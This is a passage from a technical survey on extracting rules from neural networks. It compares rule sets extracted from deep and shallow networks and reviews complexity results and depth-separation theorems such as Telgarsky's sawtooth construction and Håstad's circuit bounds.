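*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) presents a black-box method, which uses only the network's answers, and replaces the tree learner with an evolutionary algorithm. (An older method of the same name uses the network's internals.) The evolutionary algorithm starts with 100 candidate rule sets, scores each by how often it agrees with the network, and produces new candidates by combining and altering existing ones. After 200 generations, it keeps a rule set that scores well. Conditions can compare an input with a number or with another input. When several rules fire, the rule set predicts the class with the highest total weight.

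Kodavanti and colleagues tested it on three medical datasets, each time using a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They held back cases with extreme values to test how well the networks and the rules generalize. Surprisingly, the rules were often more accurate than the network on these cases. On the breast-cancer data, when the network was trained on the middle 80% of cases, it classified 75.9% of the extreme cases correctly, while the rules classified 90.9% correctly.

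That helps doctors who want accurate rules, but it also means the rules disagreed with the network on at least 15% of the extreme cases. The paper reports the rules' accuracy rather than their fidelity, although evolution selected them for fidelity. On ordinary cases in the same experiment, the network made no errors, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their fidelity. Rewarding short rule sets reduced the average number of conditions from 38.6 to 1.5 without changing this figure. So one or two conditions are enough to imitate the network on most ordinary cases, but they don't describe what it does with unusual ones.

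As with Trepan, made-up cases caused problems. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules from random inputs labelled by the network, accuracy on real cases usually fell, for example from 90.0% to 83.5% on ordinary heart-disease cases. They suggest that the network's outputs are unreliable where it had little training data, and that using random inputs fitted the rules more to those outputs. They leave varying the network's depth to future work, so their results don't test Hailesilassie's claim either.

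### What another layer costs

Craven calculated that the time Trepan takes to add one test is at most proportional to m²n³v², where m is the number of cases, n the number of inputs and v the largest number of values that a discrete input can take. The number of hidden layers doesn't appear because Craven assumes that the network takes a fixed time to answer a query. Another layer actually makes each answer slightly slower. If Trepan makes 1,000 queries for each of 15 tests, an extra layer of 100 units that receives input from 100 others adds about 150 million multiplications, which is a trivial amount for a computer.

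Fidelity doesn't always fall with depth either. In the ECLAIRE experiments, black-box trees imitated a particle-physics network with five hidden layers much better than they did a letter-recognition network with two. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but it shows that a network with few layers can be hard to imitate.

Craven notes that Trepan can also describe a hidden unit or a group of units if it queries their activations instead of the network's output. This would give some information about the hidden layers, but it would require a separate tree for each unit or group. The trees would show which inputs turn a unit on, but not how the layers below it produce that result.

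### How many queries are necessary

Exact black-box extraction can require querying every possible input. Suppose a network has n binary inputs, and all combinations but one have been tested and produced the output "no". The last combination could produce "no" or "yes", and only another query can determine which, so exact extraction requires all 2^n queries in this case. That is about a million for 20 inputs and more than 10^30 for 100.

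A single threshold unit with no hidden layer can create this problem. If the unit has a weight of 1 for every input that must be on, a weight of −1 for every input that must be off, and a bias of 0.5 minus the number of inputs that must be on, it responds to exactly one combination of inputs. Anyone who can see the weights can read off the rule immediately, but a black-box method may have to try every combination to find it.

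Approximate extraction needs far fewer queries. If rules agree with a network on all of 300 randomly chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that their fidelity is at least 99%, regardless of the number of inputs or layers. Finding the rules takes more queries than checking them, but the number depends mainly on how long the rules are. With 30 binary inputs, a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off or ignore it, so there are at most 3^300 sets of ten rules. After about 33,000 random queries, out of one billion possible ones, one can be 95% confident that every such set that matches all the answers has a fidelity of at least 99%.

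This calculation assumes that a suitable set of ten rules exists, but for parity on 30 inputs, a flat rule set needs more than 500 million rules. The calculation also gives no method for finding the right set among 3^300 candidates.

Trepan's search can fail on eight-input parity even though a short description exists. Any M-of-N test that uses only some of the inputs leaves equal numbers of odd and even cases on each branch, so it gains no information. The search therefore has no basis for choosing between conditions, as was the case when C4.5 failed on parity. More queries wouldn't help. A tree with eight tests, from "at least 1 of the 8 inputs" to "at least 8 of the 8 inputs", would compute parity exactly, but Trepan doesn't allow the same input to appear in several such tests on one path.

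Other search methods have guarantees. Craven cites a theorem by Bshouty which implies that, for binary inputs, an algorithm can use queries to learn a close approximation of any function in time polynomial in the size of the smallest decision tree that represents the function exactly. This bound doesn't depend on the number of layers in the network. However, the algorithm produces a circuit with three levels of ANDs and ORs rather than a tree. The smallest exact tree can also be enormous even when a small tree would be nearly correct.

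Craven also discusses a method by Auer and colleagues that finds the best possible tree with a fixed number of levels. Each extra level multiplies the running time by roughly the number of inputs times the number of examples, or about 20,000 for 20 inputs and 1,000 examples. The two-level version was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of 15 tasks, because two levels are often too few.

### Problems that remain hard when the weights are known

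In *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, Golea (1996) studied the computational complexity of extraction, or how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists generally call a method fast if its running time grows at most polynomially. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved this.

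Satisfiability is a classic NP-hard problem. The task is to decide whether some combination of inputs makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a condition such as "x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3". A network with one hidden layer can represent any such list, with one hidden unit per clause. The unit for this clause has weights of 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0.5, so its net input is above 0 except when x1 and x3 are off and x2 is on, the only case where the clause is false. The output unit is on only if all the hidden units are on. Deciding whether any input turns the output on is therefore the same as deciding whether all the clauses can be true together.

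Several extraction problems are therefore NP-hard for networks with just one hidden layer:

- *Finding the smallest exact flat rule set for when the output is on.* If the clauses can't all be true, this set has no rules at all, so a fast method would solve satisfiability. Accepting a set up to ten times as long as the smallest wouldn't make the problem easier, because ten times zero is still zero.
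- *Checking whether a rule holds for every input.* The rule "the output is always off" is correct only if the clauses can't all be true.
- *Finding the fewest inputs that one must change to get a different answer.* Start from any input for which the output is off. If the clauses can all be true, some set of changes turns the output on, and otherwise none does.
- *Finding the fewest inputs whose values guarantee the network's answer.* For an input that leaves the output off, the answer is zero inputs only if the output is always off.

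For a single threshold unit, the last three problems are easy. If all the inputs of Craven's unit are off, its net input is −9. The way to turn it on with the fewest changes is to make the changes that raise the sum most first. Switching on x1 adds 6 and switching on x2 adds 4, which brings the sum to 1, so two changes are enough. The first problem can be hard even for a single unit, because its flat rule set can be too long to write down. A unit that is on when at least 13 of 25 inputs are on needs 5,200,300 flat rules.

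Wurm, in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard it is to check whether extracted rules apply to a network, whether they contradict one another and whether they cover every case. For flat rules on binary inputs, the first check is NP-hard, as listed above, but contradictions are easy to find. Two rules with different conclusions conflict on some case unless one requires an input to be on and the other requires it to be off. Checking that such rules cover every case is NP-hard even without a network, because a case that no rule covers must violate at least one condition in every rule, and looking for one is a satisfiability problem. Decision trees avoid this problem because every case ends up at exactly one leaf.

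### Does more depth make these problems harder?

Deciding whether any input turns a network's output on is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. It remains so in deeper networks, because one can always add layers that copy the activations they receive. The problem also stays in NP at any depth, because anyone given such an input can verify it quickly by running the network. By this measure, deeper networks are no harder than networks with one hidden layer.

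NP-hardness is a coarse measure, however, and a finer one might separate deep networks from shallow ones. To check whether changing up to three of 100 binary inputs changes a network's output, a computer can try all 166,750 combinations, even on a network of any ordinary depth. But the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of changes allowed. For a single threshold unit, sorting the changes by their effect avoids this growth. For networks with hidden layers, how far a method can avoid it might depend on the number of layers.

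### Finding the smallest circuit

Searching for a circuit inside a network can be NP-hard too, even when the circuit only has to work on a short list of test cases. Suppose six test cases each switch on a different input, and a network has three hidden units. Unit A is on for cases 1, 2, 3 and 4, unit B for cases 1, 3 and 5, and unit C for cases 2, 4 and 6. The output is on if any hidden unit is on, so the network answers "on" in all six cases. The smallest circuit that gives the same answers with the other units off is B and C. A search that starts with the unit that is on in the most cases would pick A, and would then still need both B and C.

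With three units, one can try every combination. In general, this is the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest groups that together include every item, and it is NP-hard. The construction needs only one hidden layer. A large network may therefore contain a smaller circuit than the smallest one researchers report, and the reported size partly reflects how well they searched.

### From worst cases to trained networks

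These theorems show that, if the usual assumption about NP is correct, no fast method works for every network. They don't show that extraction is hard for the networks people train, because the networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and training on medical records or images may produce functions much easier to describe. The proofs also concern only exact answers. If only one input in a million turns an output on, finding it may be very difficult, but the rule "always off" has a fidelity of 99.9999%.

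The theorems also don't explain why DeepRED's rules for MNIST were so long, because a black-box tree gave a far shorter description that was about as faithful.

Exact questions about some networks are easy to answer at any depth. With 14 binary inputs, 16,384 queries produce a complete table of the network's answers. With 100 binary inputs, a table is impossible, but exact answers can still be feasible to compute if the first hidden layer is narrow. Suppose this layer has three threshold units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. One can go through the inputs one at a time and record which combinations of the three units' sums are possible so far. Each sum can take at most 101 values, so there are never more than about a million combinations. At the end, the three units can form at most eight on/off patterns, and running each possible pattern through the remaining layers shows every answer the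 network can give. The number of combinations depends on the width of the first hidden layer, and additional layers only make the final step slightly slower.

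## Rules from deep and shallow networks compared

The most direct way to test whether deep networks hold more complex knowledge than shallow ones is to train both on the same data, extract rules from both with the same method, and compare the rule sets. DeepRED would be a poor choice because its merging step can multiply the rules with every layer, even when the function the network computes stays simple. Bologna and Hayashi avoided this problem by building networks from which one algorithm can extract rules in the same way at any depth.

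### Networks whose boundaries are straight cuts

Their networks are called DIMLPs (Discretized Interpretable Multi Layer Perceptrons) and differ from ordinary feed-forward networks only in the first hidden layer. Each unit in this layer receives only one input and has a staircase activation function, which rounds the net input down to a multiple of 0.2 and then applies the logistic function. For example, all net inputs from 0.2 up to 0.4 give the same activation of about 0.55. The activation is constant below −5 and above 5, with 50 steps in between.

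Suppose a unit receives the brightness x of a pixel, between 0 and 1, with a weight of 10 and a bias of −5. Its activation then jumps whenever x passes a multiple of 0.02. Between two jumps, the unit passes the same number to the next layer, so changes in x can't affect the network's answer. With two inputs, the jumps divide the plane into a grid of rectangles. The network has one answer for each rectangle, however many layers follow, because the later layers depend only on these activations. The boundaries between classes therefore run along grid lines, and conditions such as "x > 0.42" can describe them exactly. In an ordinary network, the boundaries can be slanted or curved, and such conditions can only approximate them.

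Most grid lines don't matter, because the later layers give the same answer on both sides. The extraction algorithm looks for those that do:

1. For each possible cut-off, count the training examples for which it marks a change in the network's answer.
2. Build a decision tree, using the cut-off with the highest count in each region, until the tree agrees with the network on every training example. Each path is a rule.
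3. Remove conditions one at a time, starting with the one whose removal lets a rule cover the most additional examples without contradicting the network.
4. Delete rules that have become unnecessary, and shift the remaining cut-offs so that the rules cover more examples.

The rules are unordered and can overlap. Their fidelity is 100% on the training examples by construction, but it can be lower on new cases. The algorithm needs only the first layer's cut-offs and the network's answers, so it never has to describe a unit in a later layer or merge rules.

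The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of layers. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on running time that grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs and doesn't include the number of hidden layers. Shrinking an image from 784 pixels to 121 lowers this limit by a factor of nearly 1,800. Bologna and Hayashi also trained deep DIMLPs on all ten MNIST digits and reached 98.6% accuracy, compared with the 98.4% they cite for ordinary deep networks, so the unusual first layer reduced accuracy little, if at all. But they expected extraction from these networks to take too long, so they compared rule sets on smaller tasks.

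### Fives against eights

In the main comparison, networks learn to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, using 11,272 images for training and 1,866 for testing. The deep networks have four hidden layers of 784, 200, 100 and 30 units. Bologna and Hayashi first trained the layers as autoencoders and then trained the whole network on the task.

They compared these networks with ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks. Each member network has two hidden layers, with 784 and 5 units. In a bagged ensemble, each member learns from its own random sample of the training images. In an arced ensemble, which uses a form of boosting, the samples for later members are more likely to include images that earlier members got wrong.

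| | Bagged ensembles | Arced ensembles | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy, training images | 99.53% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Network accuracy, test images | 98.61% | 98.99% | 99.54% |
| Fidelity | 98.83% | 96.47% | 96.43% |
| Rule accuracy | 98.24% | 95.99% | 96.06% |
| Rules | 262 | 886 | 879 |
| Conditions per rule | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Test images the rules don't explain | 1.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

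The last row adds up the images on which the rules contradict the network and those that no rule covers. When no rule covers an image, the network supplies the answer, and the fidelity figures count this as agreement. Bologna and Hayashi give 2.2% instead of 1.9% for the bagged ensembles because of an arithmetic error (1.17% of 1,866 is 22, not 28).

The deep networks and the arced ensembles both need more than three times as many rules as the bagged ensembles. The members of the arced and bagged ensembles all have two hidden layers, so something other than depth must be able to triple the number of rules. The deep networks' higher rule count is therefore not enough to show that depth makes knowledge more complex.

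Bologna and Hayashi found no statistically significant difference in the number of rules or conditions between the arced ensembles and the deep networks. They also drew the conditions of individual rules onto the average of the images each rule covers, and saw no clear difference in strategy. Many conditions require a particular spot near the edge of a digit to contain no ink.

The two averages are close, but the number of rules varied a lot among deep networks (standard deviation 243). If each average comes from ten runs, as in the experiment on recognizing zeros, deep networks could still need about 20% more or fewer rules than arced ensembles.

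### Rule counts and closeness of fit

Bologna and Hayashi conclude that the more complex a model is, the harder it is to approximate with rules. Their results suggest a more specific explanation: approximating a network takes more rules when the network fits its training data more closely. The arced ensembles and the deep networks classify almost every training image correctly, while the bagged ensembles get about 53 wrong.

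A single unusual example can require several extra rules. Suppose the rule "IF x1 > 0.5, THEN 8" covers 200 images of an 8, and a network that fits the data more closely classifies one further image in this region, with x2 = 0.3, as a 5. The old rule must be split into at least two, such as "IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 > 0.35" and "IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 < 0.25", and the 5 needs its own rule. In the rule sets for the bagged ensembles, each training image falls under 4.5 rules on average, so one exception can force several rules to be split. By this rough estimate, 53 exceptions would add about 300 rules, or half the difference in the number of rules between the bagged and arced ensembles.

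Other results from the same study fit this explanation:

| Task | Networks | Training accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Bagged ensembles | 98.0% | 12.5 |
| Breast cancer | Arced ensembles | 100.0% | 25.2 |
| Digits 5 and 8 | Deep networks | 99.99% | 879 |
| Digits 5, 8 and one other | Deep networks | 99.47% | 678 |

The breast-cancer ensembles all have 25 members with hidden layers of 9 and 100 units, so the number of rules doubles with no change in depth or size. The extra rules don't reflect better knowledge, since the arced ensembles are slightly less accurate on new patients (96.6% against 97.1%). Adding a third digit class makes the task harder and the training set larger, yet the deep networks yield fewer rules and fit their training data less closely. This comparison is less certain because the number of rules varies considerably between networks.

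In a smaller example, Bologna, Boutay and colleagues extracted rules from two models that classify iris flowers. A set of four rules from a DIMLP ensemble was 96% accurate on the training data, and a set of ten from an ensemble of decision trees was 100% accurate. Both sets classified all the test flowers correctly. They were chosen for illustration, so they show only that a closer fit can require more rules even when the model is no deeper.

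Bologna and Hayashi also repeated the comparison of 5s and 8s with only 1,000 training images and much less training. The deep networks stopped after three passes through the data instead of 100, and each member of a bagged ensemble stopped once it was more than 97% accurate on the training images. The bagged ensembles then needed 47 rules and the deep networks 66, so the ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.4. Accuracy on test images was similar: 94.6% for the bagged ensembles and 95.3% for the deep networks. The remaining gap in rules might be due to depth, or the deep networks might have fit the training images more closely. The paper doesn't report training accuracy for these runs.

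The largest change occurred in a single deep architecture that distinguished zeros from other digits:

| Training images | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Total conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,056 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 832 | 6,066 |
| 1,500 | 97.9% | 96.1% | 96.8% | 54 | 254 |

Using an eighth of the images cut the number of rules to about a fifteenth but lowered rule accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Fidelity hardly changed, and it is 96.6% in both cases if test images that no rule covers are excluded. Most of the 832 rules therefore make very little difference on new images.

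The rule set may be smaller because the network had less data to fit and because the rules had to match its answers on fewer examples. Extracting rules from the fully trained network with only 1,500 images could separate these effects, but Bologna and Hayashi changed the amount of data for both training and extraction at once. Either way, comparing rule counts from networks trained on different amounts of data reveals little about depth.

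### How fair the comparison is

Whether the ensembles are shallow depends on how their layers are counted. Each member has two hidden layers, but the first only rounds each input separately. A DIMLP with no other hidden layer can't compute even XOR, because no unit combines two inputs before the output. Each member therefore has one hidden layer that combines inputs, while the deep networks have three. But Bologna and Hayashi note that an ensemble can be treated as a single DIMLP with an additional hidden layer, in which the members have no connections to one another. The ensemble then has three hidden layers, which makes it deep by Hailesilassie's definition.

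An ensemble is also a much larger model than any of its members. The experiment includes no single shallow network with the same accuracy as the deep ones, so it can't show the effect of depth alone. A support vector machine, which computes the same kind of function as a network with one hidden layer, might have been a better comparison. Bologna and Hayashi cite rules that Cherkassky and Dhar extracted from support vector machines for the same two digits. Those rules were 93.5% accurate, but the number of rules is unknown.

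Requiring perfect fidelity on the training data creates another difficulty. The arced ensembles and the deep networks classify practically all 11,272 training images correctly, so the algorithm has to find rules for the same images with practically the same labels. Very different numbers of rules would therefore be surprising. The networks still affect the result, because they determine which cut-offs are available and which ones the algorithm selects. The large variation between deep networks shows that the labels alone don't fix the number of rules. But some of the similarity between 886 and 879 probably comes from the method.

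Single DIMLPs and ensembles also differ in how many cut-offs are available. A single DIMLP has up to 50 per pixel, while each member of an ensemble adds its own, so an ensemble of 25, the size used for breast cancer, would have up to 1,250. More cut-offs could help the algorithm find shorter rule sets, in which case the arced ensembles' rule count is too low for a fair comparison.

Each condition compares one pixel with a fixed number, so two networks with similar rule counts might still differ considerably if their rules were written in a richer language, such as one that allows M-of-N rules.

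Finally, the two kinds of model can disagree on only a few images in this task. On average, the arced ensembles misclassify about 19 of the 1,866 test images and the deep networks about 9, so the two disagree on at most about 28. Each rule set disagrees with its own network on about 66, so the rules are too inaccurate to show how the two functions differ on these images. A harder task, on which a shallow network does much worse, might give a different result.

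### Describing the same network at different layers

Bologna later extended the method to ordinary networks. In *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, Bologna and Fossati (2020) insert a layer that rounds each value to one of many closely spaced levels. With enough levels, the network's answers hardly change. The rounding can be applied at any layer, so the rules can refer either to the inputs or to hidden units.

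They tried this on networks that diagnose thyroid disorders from 21 inputs and have two hidden layers, of ten and five units:

| What the conditions refer to | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 38.3 | 4.3 | 98.5% |
| First hidden layer | 79.7 | 4.1 | 98.3% |
| Second hidden layer | 9.8 | 2.6 | 99.7% |

All three rows describe the same networks, yet the number of rules varies by a factor of eight. The last layer gives the shortest description, as one might expect, but the first hidden layer gives a longer one than the inputs do. This may be because the task suits conditions on single inputs. A C4.5 tree, which uses such conditions, was 99.4% accurate with only seven rules. The first hidden layer mixes the inputs, so a condition on one of its units may be less useful than a condition on one input.

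A rule count is hard to interpret without knowing what the conditions refer to. For MNIST, Bologna and Fossati extracted 7,144 rules from an ensemble of three small DIMLPs, with a fidelity of 90.7%. From a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a dense hidden layer, they extracted 1,570 rules with a fidelity of 98.3%. The convolutional network's rules refer to the outputs of its last convolutional filters, while the ensemble's refer to pixels, so the smaller count doesn't mean that the convolutional network learned something simpler.

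To translate the filter conditions into pixels, Bologna and Fossati treat each rule as a new yes-or-no problem of whether it fires for a given image. Like ECLAIRE, this replaces whole rules rather than individual conditions. The translation is still long. The rule that covers the most training images (2,479) becomes 157 rules about pixels, and three others become 124, 204 and 218. These four are all among the 168 rules with the widest coverage, so they don't give a reliable estimate of the total. Bologna and Fossati think the length reflects both the complexity of what the convolutional layers compute and the large number of inputs, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

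The number of steps also affects the result. With 50 steps instead of 100, the same convolutional network needed 1,734 rules instead of 1,570.

An experiment on skin cancer used two networks of very different depths. The shallower one was a convolutional network with the same design as the one for MNIST, and it classified small grey images. The deeper one classified full-size colour images by combining a new classifier with VGG, a 16-layer network already trained to recognize a thousand kinds of objects. The small network yielded 222 rules about its filters, with 6.9 conditions per rule and a rule accuracy of 80.3%. The deeper network yielded 199 rules on average about VGG's outputs, with 5.7 conditions per rule and a rule accuracy of 83.1%. The final decision was thus no more complicated with the deeper network. But these rules leave out everything that happens below the filters, where most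 of VGG's layers are, and the two networks received different images.

### Rules about pixels from a network with 16 layers

Translating VGG's features into pixels was too slow for Bologna and Fossati. Bologna, Boutay and colleagues introduced Fidex, which makes this feasible. Fidex starts with one case and an empty rule, then repeatedly adds the condition that most increases agreement with the network among the training cases the rule covers. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training case and keeps the rules that cover the most cases until each case has at least one. Its worst-case running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but with the square of the number of training cases. One extraction still took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

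VGG, a network with 16 layers, and the rules extracted from it were both more than 99% accurate on photographs of buildings with and without cracks. FidexGlo produced 1,104 rules with an average of 14.2 conditions, which is fewer than one rule for every 25 training images. Bologna and Hayashi needed one rule for every 13 training images for the deep networks that distinguished 5s from 8s. VGG's rule set was therefore not especially large for the amount of data, but each rule had about twice as many conditions as theirs. The tasks and extraction methods also differ. To save time, FidexGlo ignored a random 95% of the pixels and 95% of the cut-offs at each step, and changing such settings can change the number of rules.

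Many of the rules for cracks require a dark spot near the centre of the image and a bright spot elsewhere. One of them covers 4,549 training images. So some of this deep network's behaviour is easy to describe in pixels, even though the complete rule set is long. Bologna, Boutay and colleagues attribute the large rule sets for images mainly to the number of training examples. Their explanation agrees with the earlier results on digits, but they didn't test it by varying the number of examples for one network.

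### Adding a hidden layer at similar accuracy

*Bern2Edge* makes a comparison in which accuracy barely varies. Its networks have activation functions whose shapes adapt during training. Each condition in a rule requires the net input of a unit in the first hidden layer to lie within a band whose limits depend partly on where the unit's activation curve turns or bends. A greedy search then selects rules that cover many cases and penalizes overlap. A small decision tree handles the cases that no rule covers.

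The table shows results for five networks that make a yes-or-no prediction from 14 census variables. The last two columns correspond to a high and a low penalty for overlap.

| Units in hidden layers | Network accuracy | Rules, high penalty | Rules, low penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.33% | 37 | 45 |
| 32 | 84.42% | 45 | 53 |
| 128 | 84.63% | 61 | 85 |
| 16, 8 | 84.33% | 29 | 39 |
| 32, 16 | 84.36% | 55 | 66 |

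Adding a second hidden layer reduces the number of rules for the network with 16 units in its first layer but increases it for the network with 32. Widening a single hidden layer increases the number every time. This may be because a wider first layer gives the search more units to choose from, rather than because the network's function is more complex.

All five networks are shallow, and there is only one of each, so chance could account for the differences between them. The method is also not very sensitive to depth, because the rules' conditions refer only to the first hidden layer, and a second layer affects the rules only through the network's answers. Rules could have at most three conditions, so the search could not find longer ones even if the function required them.

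A second experiment, on the MAGIC particle-physics data, does compare deep with shallow networks. Networks with three hidden layers needed 46 rules on average, and those with two needed 44. With a higher penalty for overlap, both needed 24. Rule accuracy was also nearly the same. However, the shallower networks had learned partly by imitating a network with three hidden layers, so they may compute much the same function as a deep network. The rules could have at most two conditions, and their fidelity was about 92% at the lower penalty, so the networks could differ in the other 8% of cases without affecting the rules.

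The choice of extraction method mattered far more. For an ordinary network with the same three hidden layers, ECLAIRE had produced 396 rules and DeepRED 5,143. That network used a different activation function, however. The rules in *Bern2Edge* are also not necessarily easier to read, because their conditions use weighted sums of up to three inputs rather than single inputs.

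## What depth allows a network to represent compactly

When researchers compared rules from deep and shallow networks, accuracy, size and closeness of fit usually changed along with depth. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing one function and proving how large a network of each depth must be to compute it. For some functions, a small deep network is enough, but any shallower network must be enormous. Researchers call such a result a depth separation.

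### Folding an interval ten times

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives an example with a single input x between 0 and 1. It uses ReLU units, which replace negative net inputs with 0. Two of them are enough for the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

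At x = 0.75, for example, this gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

A second tent map can take t(x) as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second map produces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls back to 0, and the second map produces another tent. Two compositions give two peaks and four straight pieces, and each further composition doubles both numbers. Ten compositions give a sawtooth with 512 peaks and 1,024 pieces, using only 20 units in ten hidden layers.

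A network with one hidden layer only adds up the outputs of its units. Each ReLU unit bends the total at only one point, so m units give at most m + 1 pieces, and the sawtooth needs at least 1,023 units.

Allowing some errors hardly helps. Telgarsky tests networks on evenly spaced points, here 1,024 of them, where the sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1. With 100 units in one hidden layer, the output has at most 101 pieces and crosses 1/2 at most 101 times. Between crossings, the network classifies every point the same way, so it gets about half of them wrong. It misclassifies at least 461 of the 1,024 points, or 45%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

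Most of the reduction in units comes from adding a second hidden layer. Composing five tent maps produces a sawtooth with 32 linear pieces, which a single hidden layer of 32 units can compute. Two such layers, one after the other, produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 pieces.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |

The network with one hidden layer uses one unit more than the minimum of 1,023 because it also has to set the slope at the start. By Hailesilassie's definition, the network with two hidden layers is still shallow. Greater depth saves more units when the sawtooth is finer. With 100 compositions, a network with 100 hidden layers needs 200 units, while one with two hidden layers needs more than 10^15.

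### The sawtooth as rules

Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever the sawtooth is above 1/2. This happens once around each peak, so there are 512 separate intervals, the first running from 1/2,048 to 3/2,048. A rule that compares x with fixed numbers covers a single interval, so a rule that covered two peaks would also cover the gap between them. The smallest correct flat rule set therefore has 512 rules, such as "IF x > 1/2,048 AND x < 3/2,048, THEN yes". The number is the same whether the rules come from the network with 20 units or the one with 1,024, so translating the deep network into flat rules loses the compactness that depth provided. A rule set with 90% fidelity still needs about 410 rules.

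*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the separation already appears with a single input, so the length is not due to the number of inputs.

A layered rule set stays short for parity, but not for the sawtooth if every intermediate concept has to be true or false. The sawtooth's answer changes at 1,024 values of x, and each change requires a condition with its own cut-off. Working backwards through the layers gives the same total. The answer is yes if the ninth tent map's output is between 1/4 and 3/4, which means that the eighth's is between 1/8 and 3/8 or between 5/8 and 7/8, and the number of cut-offs keeps doubling with each layer. The rules stay short only if they can pass numbers from one layer to the next, as in "IF y ≤ 1/2, THEN replace y with 2y, ELSE replace y with 2 − 2y", repeated ten times. An extraction method that describes hidden units only by cut-offs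 would lose this network's compactness even if it kept the layers separate.

### What the general theorems require

In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) uses the sawtooth to prove a general theorem. For every positive whole number k and any number of inputs, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k units can approximate. Over inputs between 0 and 1, the two networks' outputs differ by at least 1/64 on average.

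At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, but the theorem covers only shallower networks with up to 1,024, so it doesn't show that extra units can't replace layers. It begins to show this at k = 13, where the deep network has 4,402 layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a sharper version, which composes the tent map L² + 2 times. For L = 10, the deep network needs 204 units, and every network with at most ten layers and 1,024 units has an average error of at least 1/32.

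Telgarsky's 2016 theorem also covers decision trees and weighted sums of them, for which the gap is much larger. At k = 3, the network has 62 layers and 93 units, but trees with a total of 134 million nodes can't approximate it, even if each test can use a weighted sum of all the inputs. A black-box method that fits trees therefore can't describe this network well at a manageable size.

In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) prove that a network with two hidden layers can compactly represent a function that a network with one hidden layer cannot. The function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. In the deeper network, the first hidden layer approximates the square of each input coordinate, the sum of these squares gives the squared distance, and the second hidden layer computes the function from that. In a network with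 one hidden layer, each unit's activation varies along only one direction, so approximating a function that behaves the same way in every direction takes a great many units.

The theorem compares networks with one and two hidden layers, both of which count as shallow. It holds for practically all common activation functions and for any number of inputs d above some constant. Two hidden layers need a width that grows no faster than d^(19/4), whereas every network with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c, a positive constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem averages this error over a distribution of inputs constructed for the proof.

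Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, compare networks by how many linear regions they can have. A linear region is a connected part of the input space, as large as possible, on which the network computes a single linear formula. The sawtooth's regions are its 1,024 pieces. With n inputs, a hidden layer of m ReLU units gives at most

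S = C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)

regions, where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j units from m. With L hidden layers of m units each, where m is at least n, some choice of weights gives at least

q^(n(L−1)) × S

regions, where q is m/n rounded down. For two inputs and 20 units, the maximum is 211 regions with one hidden layer. It is at least 1,400 with two layers of ten units and at least 2,816 with five layers of four.

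This guarantee requires wide layers, because if m is less than 2n, q is 1 and additional layers don't increase the guaranteed number of regions. The deep networks that Bologna and Hayashi trained on 5s and 8s had 784 inputs and hidden layers as narrow as 30 units, so the theorem wouldn't cover them even if they used ReLU units. There can also be far more regions than rules, because neighbouring regions often lead to the same answer.

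### Removing a level from a rule set

Depth separations exist for rules as well as for networks. A flat rule set is a circuit of depth 2 (ANDs, then an OR), and a layered rule set is a deeper circuit. In *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, Håstad studied circuits whose gates may have any number of inputs. He proved that for every fixed depth k, there are functions that circuits of depth k can compute with a number of gates proportional to the number of input variables, while circuits of depth k − 1 need exponentially many.

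These functions alternate between ANDs and ORs. A small example takes ten pairs of inputs and is true if at least one input in every pair is on. A layered rule set needs 30 conditions for this, two for each pair and ten to combine the pairs. The smallest flat rule set has 1,024 rules of ten conditions each. Håstad's theorem means that removing a single level from a layered rule set can make it vastly larger, whatever method is used.

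Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015), in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*, extend this to rules that only have to be right most of the time. They consider functions of n inputs that have circuits of depth d, where d must be small compared with n. Any circuit of depth d − 1 with at most 2^(n^(1/(6(d−1)))) gates agrees with such a function on barely more than half of all inputs. So for large enough n, accepting lower fidelity doesn't help either. But the bound grows extremely slowly with n, and for d = 3 and a million inputs, it would rule out only circuits with up to about nine gates.

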